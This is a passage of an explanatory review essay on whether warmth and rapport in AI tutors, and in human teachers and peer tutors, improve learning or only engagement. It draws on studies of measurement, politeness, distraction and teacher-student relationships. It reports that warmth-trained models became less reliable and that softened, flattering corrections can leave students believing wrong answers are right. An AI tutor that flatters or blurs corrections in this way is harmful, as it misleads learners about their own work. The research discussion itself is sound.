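# Does Rapport with an AI Tutor Improve Learning or Only Engagement?

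## What rapport, engagement and learning mean, and how each is measured

An AI tutor is a program that explains material, checks a learner's work and answers questions. Older tutors followed scripts, often spoken by an animated character. In an LLM tutor, a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) writes a new reply each time. Researchers use the term pedagogical agent for any software character that teaches or accompanies a learner, whether it appears on screen or communicates only by text or voice. Many developers make these tutors friendly and encouraging because they assume that students learn more from a tutor they like. To test that assumption, researchers need to define and measure liking, use and learning separately, because a student may like a tutor and use it a great deal but still learn little from it.

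Suppose a student called Maya is solving 3(x + 4) = 18 and writes 3x + 4 = 18 as her next line. A neutral tutor replies, "The 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket, so 3(x + 4) is 3x + 12. Write the equation again from there." A warm tutor replies, "Thanks for showing your working, Maya. This bracket catches a lot of people. The 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket, so 3(x + 4) is 3x + 12. Let's write the equation again from there." Both replies contain the same mathematics and the same amount of help, so if Maya later does better after the second than she would have after the first, the tutor's manner made the difference. Few real comparisons isolate manner this well, because a tutor built to be friendly often also gives more hints or longer explanations.

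### Rapport and its neighbours

In *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, the psychologists Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990) defined rapport between two parties as a combination of mutual attentiveness, positivity and coordination. Mutual attentiveness means that each party is absorbed in what the other is saying or doing. Positivity is friendliness and care on both sides. Coordination is the sense of being in step, as when turns in a conversation pass smoothly and each person can anticipate the other. These components usually occur together, but not always. Old friends who are arguing may be coordinated but temporarily unfriendly, and strangers weaving past each other at a crossing coordinate without taking any interest in each other.

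On this account, rapport belongs to the pair rather than to either member, which makes the concept awkward to apply to software. Whether a language model feels anything towards Maya is an open question, so researchers usually measure only her side of the relationship. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal accepted that a person who shows interest and warmth without feeling them can still create a sense of rapport in the other person. They thought coordination was harder to fake, because it depends on being able to take the other's perspective. Something similar is probably true of AI tutors. A language model can easily produce a friendly opening, but keeping track of what Maya has misunderstood over several exchanges is a harder test.

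The balance of the components also changes over time. In the 1990 model, positivity matters more in early meetings and coordination more in later ones, while attentiveness is important throughout. Most of the research, however, stops at the first meeting. Nouwen, Sturm and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic relationships with Social Pedagogical Agents in education*, reviewed 29 studies of students' relations with on-screen, voice and text tutors. Most used a single session of 15 to 60 minutes, followed immediately by a questionnaire. In one tutoring experiment, *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), the researchers dropped a question about closeness to the tutor because a single session was too short for it to develop. If the model is right, studies of this length measure rapport at the stage when friendliness matters most.

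Warmth is the degree to which a tutor's words and behaviour signal friendliness and good intent. It is a feature of the tutor, so a researcher can vary it and even measure it with no student present. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, had replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, then used them to train models. They checked the result with an automatic score that compares how probable a text is after the words "The friend said" with how probable it is after "The stranger said". Maya's warm reply would presumably score well whether or not she read it.

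Several other features sit close to warmth:

- Politeness is wording that softens a correction or an order, such as "let's write" in place of "write". In politeness theory both corrections and orders are face threats, meaning that they challenge a person's wish to be approved of or to act freely.
- Small talk is conversation off the task, such as asking Maya about her weekend.
- Empathy, in a tutor's replies, means recognising and responding to a feeling she has expressed.
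- Humanlike appearance covers a face, a body or a natural voice, any of which can belong to a cold tutor as easily as to a warm one.

Experiments typically vary one of these cues and draw conclusions about "rapport" or "social" tutors in general. It is better to name what changed and measure rapport separately. *See You Later, Alligator* (2025) did this by varying a robot's small talk during an assembly task and measuring rapport as one outcome, using a four-item questionnaire. Even then, the cues are hard to isolate in people's minds. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), making a model more competent also made people judge it as warmer.

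### Questionnaires and logs

Most rapport scores come from questionnaires. In a typical item, from *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), participants rate their agreement with "I feel a bond between this virtual agent and myself" on a seven-point scale. No standard set of items exists, and Nouwen and colleagues found that the studies in their review used a mixture of scales, sometimes with questions written for a single study. None of these studies used the well-tested questionnaires that educational psychologists have for pupils and human teachers.

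Lin, Dinner and colleagues (2025) object in *Connection-Coordination Rapport (CCR) Scale* that robot researchers have often measured likeability, closeness or satisfaction as a proxy for rapport. Their scale has 18 short items, each rated from 1 to 5 for how much it was present in the interaction. Twelve items, including warmth, empathy and friendliness, make up a "connection" score, and the other six, including attentiveness and smooth flow, make up a "coordination" score. The rapport score is the average of the two. Participants can fill in the scale, but so can observers watching a video, which is useful when students might flatter the tutor or the experimenter.

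One of the twelve connection items, though, is "liking each other", and one of the six coordination items is "engagement". Engagement questionnaires can also measure something close to rapport. In *Development and Validation of Engagement and Rapport Scales for Evaluating User Experience*, Kurata, Saeki and colleagues (2025) wrote separate questionnaires for engagement and rapport and tried them on 71 Japanese learners of English, who talked with human tutors and with a GPT-4 agent. The engagement questionnaire has an item on whether the learner had favourable feelings towards the partner, and the rapport questionnaire has one on whether the partner seemed friendly. So when a study reports that students with more rapport were more engaged, part of the correlation may come from students answering nearly the same question twice.

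Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha for such scales. It normally lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when answers to different items rise and fall together. Kurata and colleagues found values from 0.73 to 0.93 for rapport, but a value as low as 0.24 for the items on concentration and immersion when the partner was human. A high alpha suggests that the items are consistent with one another, but it doesn't show what they measure. This trial is also limited as evidence about tutoring, because the researchers had told the human tutors not to correct learners' mistakes. Maya's tutor has to correct mistakes, and rapport seems most likely to suffer when it does.

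Engagement means how much and how willingly a student uses a tutor. Questionnaires can measure willingness, and the tutor's logs record the amount of use in minutes, messages, problems tried and return visits. Logs don't depend on what students remember or are willing to admit, but they still need interpreting. Twenty messages might mean that a student was absorbed, lost or just chatting, and the recorded time can include an hour when the tutor was open but the student was away.

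Developers often collect several of these measures together. In *LearnLM* (2024), an account of adapting Google's Gemini models to teaching, participants rated a tutor's warmth, good intentions and competence after a conversation. They also rated their interest in the topic, their willingness to use the tutor again, and whether they had reached their learning goal. That last rating is an opinion, and students can badly misjudge their own learning, as they did in a high-school mathematics trial described in PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

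### Practice scores and unaided tests

Psychologists have distrusted scores on practice problems as a measure of learning for decades. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as what an observer can see during or just after practice, and learning as the lasting change that supports later retention and transfer. Performance can understate or overstate learning. In a 1969 ladder-climbing experiment described in the paper, people who had plenty of rest climbed more rungs during training than people who had little. The tired group had caught up by a later test, so its training scores had understated what it learned. Scores tend to overstate learning when people practise the same thing repeatedly in one sitting, which raises scores during the session but usually produces less lasting learning than practice spread over time.

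AI tutors add another problem, because a score earned with the tutor's help includes the tutor's work. Maya can paste 3(x + 4) = 18 into the tutor, copy out x = 2 and receive full marks for an equation she cannot solve. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, argue that much of the research on AI in education has confused performance with learning. One of their examples is *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* by Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. According to the blog post *The Wrong Test* (2026), Deng and colleagues counted 51 studies behind their estimate for academic performance. Nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, nine clearly forbade it, and the other 33 did not report which rule applied. The average across these studies could reflect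 a lot of learning or very little.

The remedy is an unaided test, which students take without the tutor, so that it measures what they have learned. Giving the test later measures retention, or how well students remember what they were taught, which Pan and Bjork (2020) think of over weeks, months and years. Including new kinds of problems measures transfer, the ability to use what was taught on problems that were not. Maya would show retention by solving 5(x + 2) = 35 a week later. She would show transfer if she could turn a word problem about ticket prices into an equation with a bracket and expand it correctly, provided the tutor had never set her a similar problem.

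*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) shows how the measures fit together, although it compared AI with no AI and did not vary warmth. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Some were allowed to use AI and others were not. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and about a week later took another test and wrote a second essay, again without it. The first essay measures what students could hand in, while the tests and the second essay measure what they knew. The two can differ greatly. The few students who had the AI write for them handed in better first essays, but they had no such advantage in their unaided essays a week later.

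### Effect size and random assignment

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers convert differences between groups to a common scale. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Take invented numbers. Students with a warm tutor average 73 on an unaided test, students with a neutral tutor average 70, and the standard deviation is 15. Then

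d = (73 − 70) / 15 = 0.2.

If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the warm group scores at about the 58th percentile of the neutral group. The same three points would give d = 0.3 in a class whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, so effect sizes from very different groups of students are not strictly comparable. Some papers report g, which is d with a slight correction for small samples.

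A small study can also easily miss an effect of 0.2, or find one by chance when there is none. With 100 students in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the three-point difference runs from about −1 to +7 points, so a study of that size could not rule out that warmth has no effect or that it has a moderate benefit. Small experiments that find "no significant difference" in learning therefore often had too few students to detect an effect of this size.

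The calculation does not establish cause. Suppose a survey shows that students who like their AI tutor score higher. Liking the tutor may have led them to work harder, but it is just as possible that getting answers right led them to like the tutor, or that students who already enjoyed algebra both liked the tutor and did well on the test. Random assignment addresses this problem by letting chance decide which student gets which tutor. Any differences between the groups in prior knowledge, interest and temperament are then due to chance, which the confidence interval takes into account.

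Randomly assigning students to a warm tutor tests the effect of the tutor's warmth, not of rapport, which students may or may not develop. If the warm group learns more, warmth caused the difference. If the students within that group who reported the most rapport also learned the most, that is again only a correlation. Rapport may have helped them learn, or learning well may have increased their rapport.

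### Learning per hour, and hours

A warm tutor could raise learning by helping students learn more from each hour with it or by leading them to spend more hours with it. Contractor and Reyes draw the same distinction for AI in general, between how much students learn from a fixed amount of time and how they allocate their time. They held the available time fixed to study how much students learned from it. In many experiments, it is unclear which effect was measured. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) re-examined the studies that Deng and colleagues had pooled. In 38 of 63 comparisons, they could not tell whether the ChatGPT group and the control group had spent the same time learning.

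The two routes can have opposite effects on learning. Suppose Maya gains one test point per hour with a neutral tutor and uses it for ten hours a term, gaining ten points. A warm tutor spends some of each hour on pleasantries, so she gains only 0.9 points per hour, but she likes it enough to use it for twelve hours and gains 10.8 points. A laboratory study with a fixed session would correctly find the warm tutor slightly worse, while a term-long trial in which students chose their own hours would correctly find it slightly better. This assumes that she spends the two extra hours on algebra, learns at the same rate, and doesn't cut back on homework to make time for them.

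## Why rapport could help learning and why it could hurt

A friendly tutor might improve learning in some ways and impair it in others, and several of these effects could occur in the same session. A final test score cannot separate them, but they should differ in how they change what students do during a session, how much they know after a fixed amount of study, and how long they study when they can stop whenever they like.

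### Treating software as a person

Nearly every argument for a warm tutor depends on a claim in Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's 1996 book *The Media Equation*. They argued that people respond to computers and other media much as they respond to other people, without deciding to and without believing that the machine is a person. Their explanation was that the brain evolved when only living creatures, mostly humans, gave off rich social signals, so it has no separate way of handling praise from a computer. They thought that neither age nor experience would change this: "*All* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media."

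Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated one of the experiments behind the claim. A desktop computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. People tend to rate someone more kindly when that person asks for the rating. The original 1994 study, with ten people in each group, found the same pattern with computers. The computer scored 5.6 on the researchers' index when participants rated it on the same machine and 4.5 when they used the other one. Heyselaar had 132 participants and found 5.7 in both groups.

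This is strong evidence against the words "all" and "automatically", but weaker evidence against people responding socially to an LLM tutor. The computer in the experiment never used "I" or the participant's name and never expressed a feeling, while a language model can do all three in one reply. Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. If so, the effect would fade for chatbots too. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-repeat of a 2019 study, gives this some support. A humanlike conversational style still made a chatbot feel more like a social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in the earlier study. People may also be developing a separate set of social habits for machines, an idea that *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes as an extension of the original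 theory.

A direct test would give two groups of students the same warm tutoring messages and tell one group that a person wrote them. If warmth had the same effect in both groups, Reeves and Nass's media equation would hold for tutoring. The media equation alone implies nothing about learning. But a student who doesn't respond to the tutor socially won't make an effort for its sake or feel embarrassed in front of it, so several of the supposed benefits of rapport would disappear.

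### Trying harder to understand

The psychologist Richard Mayer links social response to learning. *Research based principles for designing multimedia instruction* (Mayer, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of mental work that compete for limited working memory. Essential processing is the work of taking in the material as presented, and complex material requires more of it. Generative processing is the work of making sense of the material. Extraneous processing is effort wasted because of poor design.

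According to Mayer's social agency theory, a social cue such as a conversational style makes the learner feel that she and the instructor are partners. Mayer and Fiorella (2021), in *Principles Based on Social Cues in Multimedia Learning*, argue that this feeling motivates generative processing. The theory draws on ordinary conversation, where listeners assume that a speaker is trying to tell them something relevant and try to work out what it is. On this theory, Maya, the student with the bracket to expand, would ask herself why the 3 also multiplies the 4, when she might otherwise have copied the line, and she would benefit without spending extra time with the tutor.

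Lindhaus, Bolin and colleagues tested the steps in this chain in *Toward the role of social agency in explaining the personalization effect*. For some readers, they changed 60 instances of "the" to "your" (as in "your eye") in a 915-word textbook passage on the human eye. In an online experiment with 66 university students, readers rated the personal version as clearly more conversational (3.7 against 2.5 on a six-point scale), but its readers reported no more involvement in the task and scored no better on comprehension or transfer. A second experiment, with 77 tenth-grade students in their ordinary biology lessons, produced the same pattern.

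Involvement didn't increase, though the theory depends on it. Apparently readers can feel that a text is speaking to them without thinking any harder about it. The finding on test scores is weaker evidence, because neither experiment had even half the people it needed. The researchers expected an effect size of 0.42, and a comparison of two groups needs about 180 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that size. An earlier study using the same passage found gains in both transfer and involvement.

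Melville (2016), in *The Role of Social Agency in Student Learning*, is more favourable to personal wording. Across five experiments, its benefit depended on the reader's need to belong, so a class average could hide a gain for some students. Melville also found signs that personal wording helped by changing readers' opinions of the material, which is not quite the partnership that Mayer describes. Social agency theory would be best confirmed by a rise in effort followed by a rise in transfer, among students who all study for the same time. Better scores with no rise in effort would need another explanation.

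### Corrections and embarrassment

Politeness theory, which the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed, concerns the moment when a tutor has to tell a student she is wrong. The theory calls the wish to be approved of "positive face" and the wish to act freely "negative face". Wang, Johnson and colleagues, in *The Politeness Effect*, illustrate both with a tutor for factory-simulation software who tells a learner, "You did not save your factory. Save it now." The criticism threatens positive face and the order threatens negative face. The tutor can reduce these threats in several ways:

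- Leave out the criticism and only suggest saving the factory.
- Blame nobody: "The factory parameters need saving."
- Leave the learner a choice: "Do you want to save the factory now?"
- Make it a joint task: "How about if we save our factory now?"

Wang and colleagues suggest that such wording could motivate learners as well as spare their feelings, because a hint phrased as a question leaves them in control and "we" treats them as active partners in solving the problem. In their small experiment, learners with a polite tutor scored higher than learners with a blunt one. If reduced face threat is the reason, politeness should help most where students receive many corrections and mind being told what to do, and it should make no difference in a lesson without corrections.

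In Brown and Levinson's account, how much a correction threatens face depends on the social distance between the two people, their relative power and the size of the imposition. A human tutor is often a stranger and usually in charge. An AI tutor has less power over Maya, who can close the window, so its corrections may sting less to begin with, and politeness may make less difference.

Embarrassment can also stop students from revealing that they are lost. Person, Kreuz and colleagues (1995), in *Pragmatics and Pedagogy*, studied recordings of graduate students tutoring undergraduates in research methods and high-school students tutoring seventh graders in algebra. They observed that students typically hide gaps in their knowledge. One seventh grader twice denied having difficulty with word problems when the tutor asked. When the tutor then set one, the student said, "Ah, I can't write the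 equations."

A student who trusts the tutor might have admitted this at once, leaving more of the session for teaching. Researchers could test this idea by comparing logs from sessions of equal length. Students with a warm tutor should ask more questions, risk more wrong answers and say more often that they are confused. If their scores rise but they do none of these things more often, feeling safe is not the reason. Students may also feel safe with any program because no person is watching, in which case they would admit confusion just as often to a neutral tutor. And the tutor in the transcript found the gap by being slightly impolite and refusing to take the student's word.

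### Coming back for more practice

The simplest argument for rapport is that people spend more time on what they enjoy. Maya might open a warm tutor on an evening when she would have skipped a neutral one, and solve ten more equations. If that is all rapport does, its effect should appear when students choose how long to study but disappear when everyone gets the same 20 minutes, as in Lindhaus and colleagues' classroom experiment. They note that they did not examine whether personal wording leads students to study longer.

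The main doubt is whether the attraction lasts. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked with a chatbot over three weeks and rated their relationship with it. They began enthusiastically, but their scores for intimacy and likability fell with each conversation. A rise in use during the first week of term would therefore be poor evidence for this argument unless it lasted until the end of term.

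### Attention spent on the tutor

Social cues also take up attention. *The Cognitive-Affective-Social Theory of Learning in digital Environments (CASTLE)* (Schneider, Beege and colleagues, 2021) summarises cognitive load theory, which starts from the limits of working memory. A task's load grows with the number of elements a learner must handle at once and shrinks with what she already knows. An experienced student solving an equation expands 3(x + 4) in one step. Maya still has to keep track of the multiplier, the two terms and the equals sign separately, and a question about her weekend adds another element.

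The closest evidence comes from research on "seductive details", which are interesting but irrelevant additions to a lesson. *Seductive details hamper learning even when they do not disrupt* describes a classic example in which pictures and short anecdotes about the effects of lightning strikes worsened recall and understanding of how lightning forms. Across 35 years of studies, the harm is small to moderate. The review of earlier work in *Punchline with(out) purpose* (2026) adds that the harm has appeared specifically among learners with less prior knowledge or lower achievement. Schools often buy tutors for these students.

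This applies to some warm cues more than others. Small talk and jokes look a lot like the lightning anecdotes. The warm reply in Maya's example adds only about a dozen friendly words to the same explanation, which seem unlikely to take much attention away from the algebra. Some humanlike behaviour may direct attention to the right place. Mayer and Fiorella (2021), in *Multimedia Learning with Animated Pedagogical Agents*, list such signalling, along with social agency, among the possible reasons why on-screen characters help. If distraction is the problem, it should hurt beginners on difficult material most, and recordings of where students look, such as children's gaze during a robot's lesson, should show their attention leaving the task.

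In *Can Less be More?*, Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme propose that in a short session, learning rises as a robot tutor shows more social behaviour, peaks when that behaviour is near the level the student expected, and then falls. Over a longer period, students' expectations adjust, and a more social robot should do better. They offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that they had few data points from which to draw the curves. In their account, familiarity makes a tutor's warmth less distracting, whereas in the practice argument it makes that warmth less appealing.

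### Corrections that no longer correct

A tutor can correct a student so politely that the student doesn't realize the answer was wrong. In one of the transcripts that Person and colleagues studied, a tutor asked what an inferential statistic is, and the student wrongly described it as information about what might happen in the future. The tutor's reply began with "Also", as though the answer had been right. In an algebra session, a tutor answered "Right" to a method that did not work, then recommended another as the one most people prefer. Maya's tutor would make the same mistake if it wrote, "Nice start! Another way people write the next line is 3x + 12 = 18." She could reasonably conclude that 3x + 4 = 18 was also correct.

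Person and colleagues chose these examples to show what can happen. They did not count how often it happened or measure how much it hurt learning. Other research suggests that the harm could be substantial. In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) pooled 435 studies and found that feedback had an average effect of 0.48, but the effect depended heavily on how much information the feedback conveyed. *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings*, a review by Bonnefon, de Neys and Feeney, presents evidence that politeness strains mental resources and leaves people unsure what the speaker meant.

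A researcher can check whether softened corrections mislead students by asking them, right after a correction, whether their original answer was right. If students with the warm tutor say yes more often than other students, and go on to repeat the error, softening has done harm. The risk probably varies by subject. Tutors in the research-methods sessions seemed to rely on politeness more than the algebra tutors did, perhaps because a research design, unlike an equation, has no plainly right answer, though the students also differed in age. Person and colleagues recommend that tutors, who can still be friendly, warn students in advance that they will sometimes hear "No, your answer is wrong."

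### Tutors that do the thinking

A tutor that aims to please may step in too early, because helping is friendly and watching someone struggle is uncomfortable. Person and colleagues found that human tutors often did the students' work for them. One tutor chose the operation and left the student to supply a number, asking, "And you want to multiply that by ... ?" Another drew the conclusion from an experiment's results and then praised the student, who had contributed only "It had no effect."

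This should produce good scores during practice and poor ones on an unaided test, and the logs should show the tutor supplying a growing share of the steps. In a transcript that Person and colleagues offer as a better model, the tutor added nothing to what the student had already said and kept asking what came next. A tutor can be warm while doing that, so experiments on warmth need to hold the amount of help constant.

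A student who has had a pleasant, easy session may also believe she has learned more than she has. In an experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues, students felt they had learned more from the kind of physics class that taught them less. False confidence harms a student later if she stops practising because she thinks she has finished, though it doesn't reduce what she already knows. Comparing students' predicted scores with their actual scores on an unaided test would reveal overconfidence. Lindhaus and colleagues took a similar measure and found that readers of the personal text were no more overconfident than readers of the formal one. Conversational wording alone may therefore not mislead people, though praise might.

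### When engagement rises and learning falls

The table shows what each argument implies for studies that fix study time and for studies that let students choose it.

| Effect of rapport | Unaided score after equal study time | Study time when students choose |
|---|---|---|
| More effort to make sense of the material | Higher | No clear prediction |
| Less embarrassment over corrections | Higher | Possibly longer |
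| Readier admission of confusion | Higher | No clear prediction |
| More willingness to practise | Same | Longer |
| Attention drawn to social cues | Lower | No clear prediction |
| Corrections too soft to inform | Lower | No clear prediction |
| Tutor does the thinking | Lower | Possibly shorter, as tasks finish sooner |
| Pleasant session mistaken for learning | Same | Shorter, if students stop when they feel ready |

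In the earlier example, Maya spent 20 per cent more time with a warm tutor, learned 10 per cent less per hour and still came out ahead. A larger loss would reverse that result, and another invented example shows where the balance lies. Suppose she spends 60 minutes a week with a neutral tutor and 72 with a warm one. If her learning per minute falls by a fraction x, her total learning is 1.2 × (1 − x) times what it was. She breaks even when

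1.2 × (1 − x) = 1, so x = 1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 0.167.

If learning per minute falls by more than 16.7 per cent, she learns less in total despite the extra time. She reaches that threshold if she and the tutor chat for 12 of the 72 minutes each week, which leaves the same hour of algebra as before. If they chat for 18 minutes, she does 54 minutes of algebra and learns 10 per cent less, while the developer's logs record a 20 per cent rise in engagement.

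For any rise in practice time g, the break-even loss is g/(1 + g). A 10 per cent rise can offset a loss of 9.1 per cent, and a 50 per cent rise can offset a loss of a third. These figures assume that every minute of practice is worth the same. If later minutes teach less than earlier ones, the break-even loss is smaller. For example, if learning grew with the square root of time, a 20 per cent rise in practice would offset a loss of only 8.7 per cent. But if Maya used her extra 12 minutes on another day of the week, the benefits of spacing could make them worth more than her average minute.

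## What human teachers, peer tutors and student ratings show

The case for warm AI tutors usually starts from human teaching. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser et al., 2026) argues that human tutoring works partly because tutors and students form caring relationships, and that AI tutors will have to connect with students as well as explain things. But much of the evidence on human teaching comes from studies of classroom teachers or of teenagers helping each other with algebra, and nearly all of it is correlational.

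### Teachers and their students

*The Influence of Affective Teacher–Student Relationships on Students' School Engagement and Achievement* (Roorda, Koomen and colleagues, 2011) pooled 99 studies, most of them American, of 129,423 students from preschool to the end of high school. Each study measured the relationship between a teacher and an individual student, typically by asking one of them about closeness (warmth and openness) or conflict. The paper left out measures of how well the teacher explained things or kept order, so its results concern the emotional side of the relationship. It examined how the relationship was associated with engagement, which here includes effort, participation and interest in school, and with achievement.

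Their results are correlations (r), which range from −1 to 1 and are 0 when two measures are unrelated. The table gives the averages Roorda and colleagues found.

| Outcome | Positive relationship | Negative relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, all studies | 0.39 | −0.32 |
| Engagement, same person or method for both measures | 0.41 | −0.42 |
| Engagement, different people or methods | 0.23 | −0.30 |
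| Achievement, all studies | 0.16 | −0.15 |
| Achievement, school grades | 0.24 | −0.15 |
| Achievement, test scores | 0.07 | −0.15 |

A good relationship with a teacher correlated more than twice as strongly with engagement as with achievement. A second calculation, which allows for real differences between studies, lowered the correlation with engagement to 0.34 and left the correlation with achievement at 0.16. Part of the correlation with engagement also comes from having the same student report on both, since a cheerful mood can raise her ratings of her teacher's kindness and her own effort. When the relationship and engagement were measured by different people or methods, the correlation fell to 0.23.

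Grades and test scores differed even more. Teachers give the grades, and Roorda and colleagues suspect that a teacher's affection for a student influences them. Grades may also reward homework and taking part, which engaged students do more of. On tests, the correlation was only 0.07. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the two measures have in common, which in this case is about half of one per cent. The usual conversion to an effect size, which assumes two groups of equal size, gives

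d = 2r / √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.14.

So even if the correlation were entirely causal, the benefit would be smaller than the 0.2 in the invented comparison of a warm and a neutral tutor, and a school would need a large trial to detect it.

Roorda and colleagues think that good relationships improve achievement partly by making students more engaged. Across the 26 studies that reported it, the correlation between engagement and achievement was 0.29. The correlation between relationships and engagement was 0.34, so if engagement were the only connection between relationships and achievement, their correlation should be about 0.34 × 0.29, or 0.10. The actual correlation was 0.16, so there may be another connection, but the comparison is rough because the three correlations come from different sets of studies.

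Conflict with a teacher had a correlation of −0.15 with test scores, about twice as strong as the correlation between closeness and scores. Avoiding hostility may therefore matter more for learning than adding affection. But conflict also depends heavily on the child. Disruptive students tend to quarrel with one teacher after another, and their behaviour could lower their scores by itself.

A more recent and much larger synthesis, *Teacher-Student Relationships and Student Outcomes* (Emslander, Holzberger and colleagues, 2025), combined 26 earlier meta-analyses covering about 2.64 million students. It found large links, similar in size, between good relationships and eight kinds of outcome, including academic achievement, motivation, well-being, and belonging and engagement. That conflicts with the gap between engagement and achievement in the 2011 analysis, possibly because some meta-analyses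 define a good relationship more broadly. Roorda and colleagues mention one from 2007 that counted encouraging higher-order thinking along with empathy and warmth. A teacher who gets students to think harder would presumably raise achievement even if they didn't like her. The narrower definition is more useful for studying AI tutors, because developers can make a tutor friendlier without making it teach better.

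Both analyses found stronger links among older students, although teenagers are commonly thought to care more about their friends than their teachers. In the 2011 data, the correlation between good relationships and achievement was 0.14 in primary school and 0.20 in secondary school. However, the secondary-school studies of engagement more often relied on students' own reports of both their relationships and their engagement, which exaggerates the age difference for engagement.

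### Why the correlations do not settle cause

As with liking an AI tutor, a good relationship with a teacher may accompany better marks without causing them. Teachers find it easier to be close to a student who hands in her homework, and a supportive home could give Maya both good marks and an easy manner with adults. Or her teacher may be both kind and good at explaining algebra, and the kindness may have no effect on her marks.

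Measuring the relationship first and achievement later gives slightly better evidence that the relationship affects achievement. In nine studies that measured achievement at least one school grade later, Roorda and colleagues found the same correlation of 0.16. A passing mood can't explain that link, but Maya would still have the same home and most of the same study habits a year later, and Roorda and colleagues say their analysis does not permit conclusions about causality. *The longitudinal associations between teacher-student relationships and school outcomes* (Di Lisio, Halty and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research that followed students over time and concluded that better relationships can protect against disengagement and underachievement, especially among vulnerable students. Lasting differences in students' homes and study habits could explain that pattern too.

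An experiment would have to change the relationships between teachers and students. Schools run programmes that try to do this, and *Meta-Analysis and Common Practice Elements of Universal Approaches to Improving Student-Teacher Relationships* (Kincade, Cook and Goerdt, 2020) reviews those aimed at whole classes and whole schools. But even a randomised trial of such a programme might not isolate the effect of the relationships. If a course trains teachers both to greet students at the door and to run calmer lessons, the calmer lessons alone could raise scores.

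### Insults between friends

Studies of peer tutoring, in which one student teaches another, have recorded what partners say to each other, and they suggest that rapport does not always sound friendly. Friends are often rude to each other, and in Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's model, positivity matters less as a relationship matures. In *Rudeness and Rapport*, Ogan, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) suspected that tutoring software that is always polite might come to seem distant.

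The researchers analysed online chats between students in grades 8 to 10 at an American high school. Fifty-four pairs were friends and six were strangers. One student in each pair was randomly chosen to tutor the other. Everyone took a short algebra test, prepared alone for 20 minutes, worked with their partner for an hour, and then took an equivalent test. The researchers coded the messages for 13 features, such as laughter, insults and capital letters, and used a statistical procedure to group these into four styles. One style, face threat, combined insults, bragging or condescension, complaints about the partner, and challenges. In one exchange, a tutee wrote "your horrible at this". The tutor thanked her partner, said she was trying, and told the tutee to restart the problem.

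Among friends, tutors learned more when their tutees used more face threat (coefficient 0.375, p = 0.03). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no relationship. Among strangers, tutors learned less when their tutees used more face threat (coefficient −0.678). Ogan and colleagues propose that software companions should start out polite and tease more over several sessions.

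The data are too weak to support much of this. The full model for friends explained only 7 per cent of the variation in learning, and its overall p-value was 0.1. The result for strangers comes from six pairs. Friends gained 0.02 on average between the two tests, with a standard deviation of 0.28, while strangers' scores fell by 0.17. Students are unlikely to have forgotten algebra in an hour, so the fall may reflect tiredness, a harder second test or chance. The two groups could also have differed in other ways, because students signed up with their own friends and the strangers included students who had nobody to bring.

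The researchers say that a friendly tone increased the benefit of face threat, but their model gives a negative coefficient for the interaction between the two. That would ordinarily mean that face threat helped less when tutees were more positive.

The face-threat score counts challenges as well as insults, and the challenges may be what mattered. A tutee who challenges an explanation forces the tutor to think it through again. Consistent with this, tutors answered 57 per cent of face threats with messages that had no social content, most of which were probably about the algebra, compared with 46 per cent of positive messages. If challenges are what helped, a polite "Why did you subtract there?" should work as well as an insult.

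The finding also concerns what the tutor learned from a rude tutee, whereas Maya is the tutee. The closest software equivalent is a teachable agent, a character that students learn by teaching. *Peer Tutoring Studies*, an overview of work by Justine Cassell's research group, describes a study in which students who insulted such an agent were more likely to learn than students who were polite to it. Students who called the agent "you" were also more likely to learn than those who called it "she" or "it". These students may have been more absorbed in the task, which could explain both the insults and the learning. Neither result is a reason for an AI tutor to insult Maya.

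### Twelve pairs over five weeks

Cassell's group followed the chat study with a longer one, in which 12 pairs of young teenagers met face to face for five weekly sessions. Half the pairs were friends and half were strangers. In each session, the partners chatted, then took turns tutoring each other in linear equations, and the tutor had a sheet of worked solutions. The researchers measured rapport with a questionnaire after every session and with ratings from three observers, who scored 30-second video clips from 1 to 7. The observers saw the clips in random order, so they rated each clip without knowing how the session had developed.

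This design addresses a weakness of most research on tutors, which stops after one meeting. But 12 pairs are very few, and it isn't certain that the students learned, which makes it hard to tell what helped them. *Similarity in Observable Behaviors* (Sinha, 2016) reports a p-value just under 0.1 for their improvement from the first test to the last.

Sinha, Zhao and Cassell (2015), in *Exploring Socio-Cognitive Effects of Conversational Strategy Congruence in Peer Tutoring*, looked at praise, references to shared experiences, and self-disclosure, such as admitting to doing badly on the first test. They noted when each partner disclosed something, then stretched or compressed one partner's timeline to match the other's as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch measures how differently the two partners timed their disclosures.

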